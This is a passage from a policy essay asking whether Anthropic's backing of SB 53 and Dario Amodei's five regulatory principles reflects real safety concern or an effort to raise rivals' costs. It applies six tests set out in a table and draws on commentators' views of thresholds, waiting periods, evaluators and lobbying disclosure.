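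A firm that sincerely cares about safety would ask for rules that bind its competitors, just as a firm trying to hurt them would. Amodei argues that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk. If so, a purely voluntary scheme can't protect the public, however carefully Anthropic behaves. An effective rule would have to raise some competitors' costs, because a rival that had skipped a required test would have to pay to run it.

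The open-weight dispute shows that a commercial advantage and a real difference in risk can go together. Many open-weight models are available online with their refusals already removed. Supporters say this helps security researchers study how models behave. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that she doesn't really believe this and thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. If a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, there is good reason to treat it differently because nobody can restore its filters. For a model that can't do much harm, the same treatment would mainly protect closed developers from competition.

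The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the campaign for AI rules looks like regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that firms capture regulators over years and mostly out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public and people distrust the industry. Amodei's essays fit his description of an open debate, but a draft bill that Anthropic shared with only a few offices fits it less well.

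There is also reason to doubt that Anthropic is only trying to hurt its rivals. Many people who worry about AI think its proposals don't go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Such a ban would stop the leading developers' most ambitious work. Amodei opposes a ban, but he has proposed several rules that go beyond Anthropic's current practice, which a firm interested only in burdening others would have no need to do.

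### Testing a proposal

A firm's motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to examine how a proposal is designed and how the firm promotes it. The table applies six tests to Anthropic's support for SB 53 and to Amodei's five principles.

| Test | SB 53 | The five principles |
|---|---|---|
| Does the proposer already meet the duty? | Mostly yes | Partly |
| Does the rule bind the proposer at real cost? | Very little | Yes, if the law keeps the waiting period and the power to block models |
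| Does it follow risk or company size? | Both: computing power and revenue | Mainly capability; the effect on small firms is unclear |
| Who writes and applies it? | Legislators and the attorney general, but each firm writes its own framework | An agency would set thresholds; agencies or licensed outsiders would test |
| Would the firm accept an amendment that hurts it? | Little evidence | Some evidence that it would |
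| Does the firm disclose its lobbying? | Spending and public endorsement, yes | The essay is public, but the related draft bill came out through a leak |

A firm that already meets a duty has shown that it can live with it, but a law requiring that duty also adds little to its burden. For example, Anthropic risked little by endorsing SB 53, because it had already had a published safety framework for two years and the bill's fines reach only $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy. The law binds the company to the compliance framework, which may promise less than the policy does.

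SB 53 is a poor tool for hurting small competitors, because its revenue threshold spares them the fixed costs that would burden them most. The rivals it would affect are OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, all of which can afford the reporting it requires. At the Seoul summit, such companies had also promised much of what the law requires, so for them it comes close to enforcing a duty they had already accepted. The threshold's weakness is that small developers can also build dangerous models.

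The framework Anthropic published in June 2026 also combines a computing threshold with one for revenue or spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei's later principles rely more on what a model can do, which tracks risk more closely. But if Congress drops the revenue threshold, it will need another way to keep the cost of evaluators from driving out small firms. The government could pay for the tests or charge each developer a fee proportional to its revenue. In the example with a fixed cost of 5, a fee of 0.05 per unit would cost the large firm 5 and the small one 0.50.

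The waiting period would apply to "much more capable" models, so whether it hurts Anthropic depends on what Congress decides to compare them with. If Congress compares each model with the best one from any developer, only the leaders have to wait, and followers can catch up. That would partly achieve what Howard suggests and would hurt Anthropic. If Congress compares each model with the developer's own previous one, followers have to wait too, and the leader's advantage is safer. The two versions of the 2023 White House pledge differed on the same point.

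Anthropic's own 14-day wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it wants in law. One would expect this gap from a firm that accepts a burden only if others share it, since a longer wait would put it behind competitors that don't wait at all. But one would also expect it from a firm that hopes the law never passes, and the two are hard to tell apart until a bill comes to a vote.

The five principles are better than the October draft on who applies the rule. Licensed testers and agency staff would have less reason to please a developer than evaluators it chooses and pays. But Amodei's outline leaves a lot open, and the Mattel case is a reason to read the licensing provisions carefully. For example, a clause that let a developer license its own safety team would favor the companies with the largest teams. Mowshowitz also doubts that the first three principles would have much force, because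 a company could fill a risk report with reassuring material and still comply.

The best evidence of a company's motive is whether it accepts amendments that would burden it. Amodei has already accepted one by insisting that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits, and the promised changes on preemption may turn out to be another. Legislators could also propose having a government office assign the evaluators, applying the waiting period first to whichever company has the most capable model, or letting officials suspend a model for a few days before a judge reviews the decision. Anthropic might have a legitimate reason to refuse any one of these. The last, for example, would expose it to a hostile administration. If it refused all of them and kept asking for the clauses that burden other companies, the critics would have a much stronger case.

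Outsiders can only apply these tests if they know what a firm is asking for. US law requires companies to report how much they spend on lobbying Congress and which bills they lobby on, but not the wording they suggest. The public could read Anthropic's draft because it leaked. Critics found the preemption clause almost at once, and Anthropic promised to change it within days.
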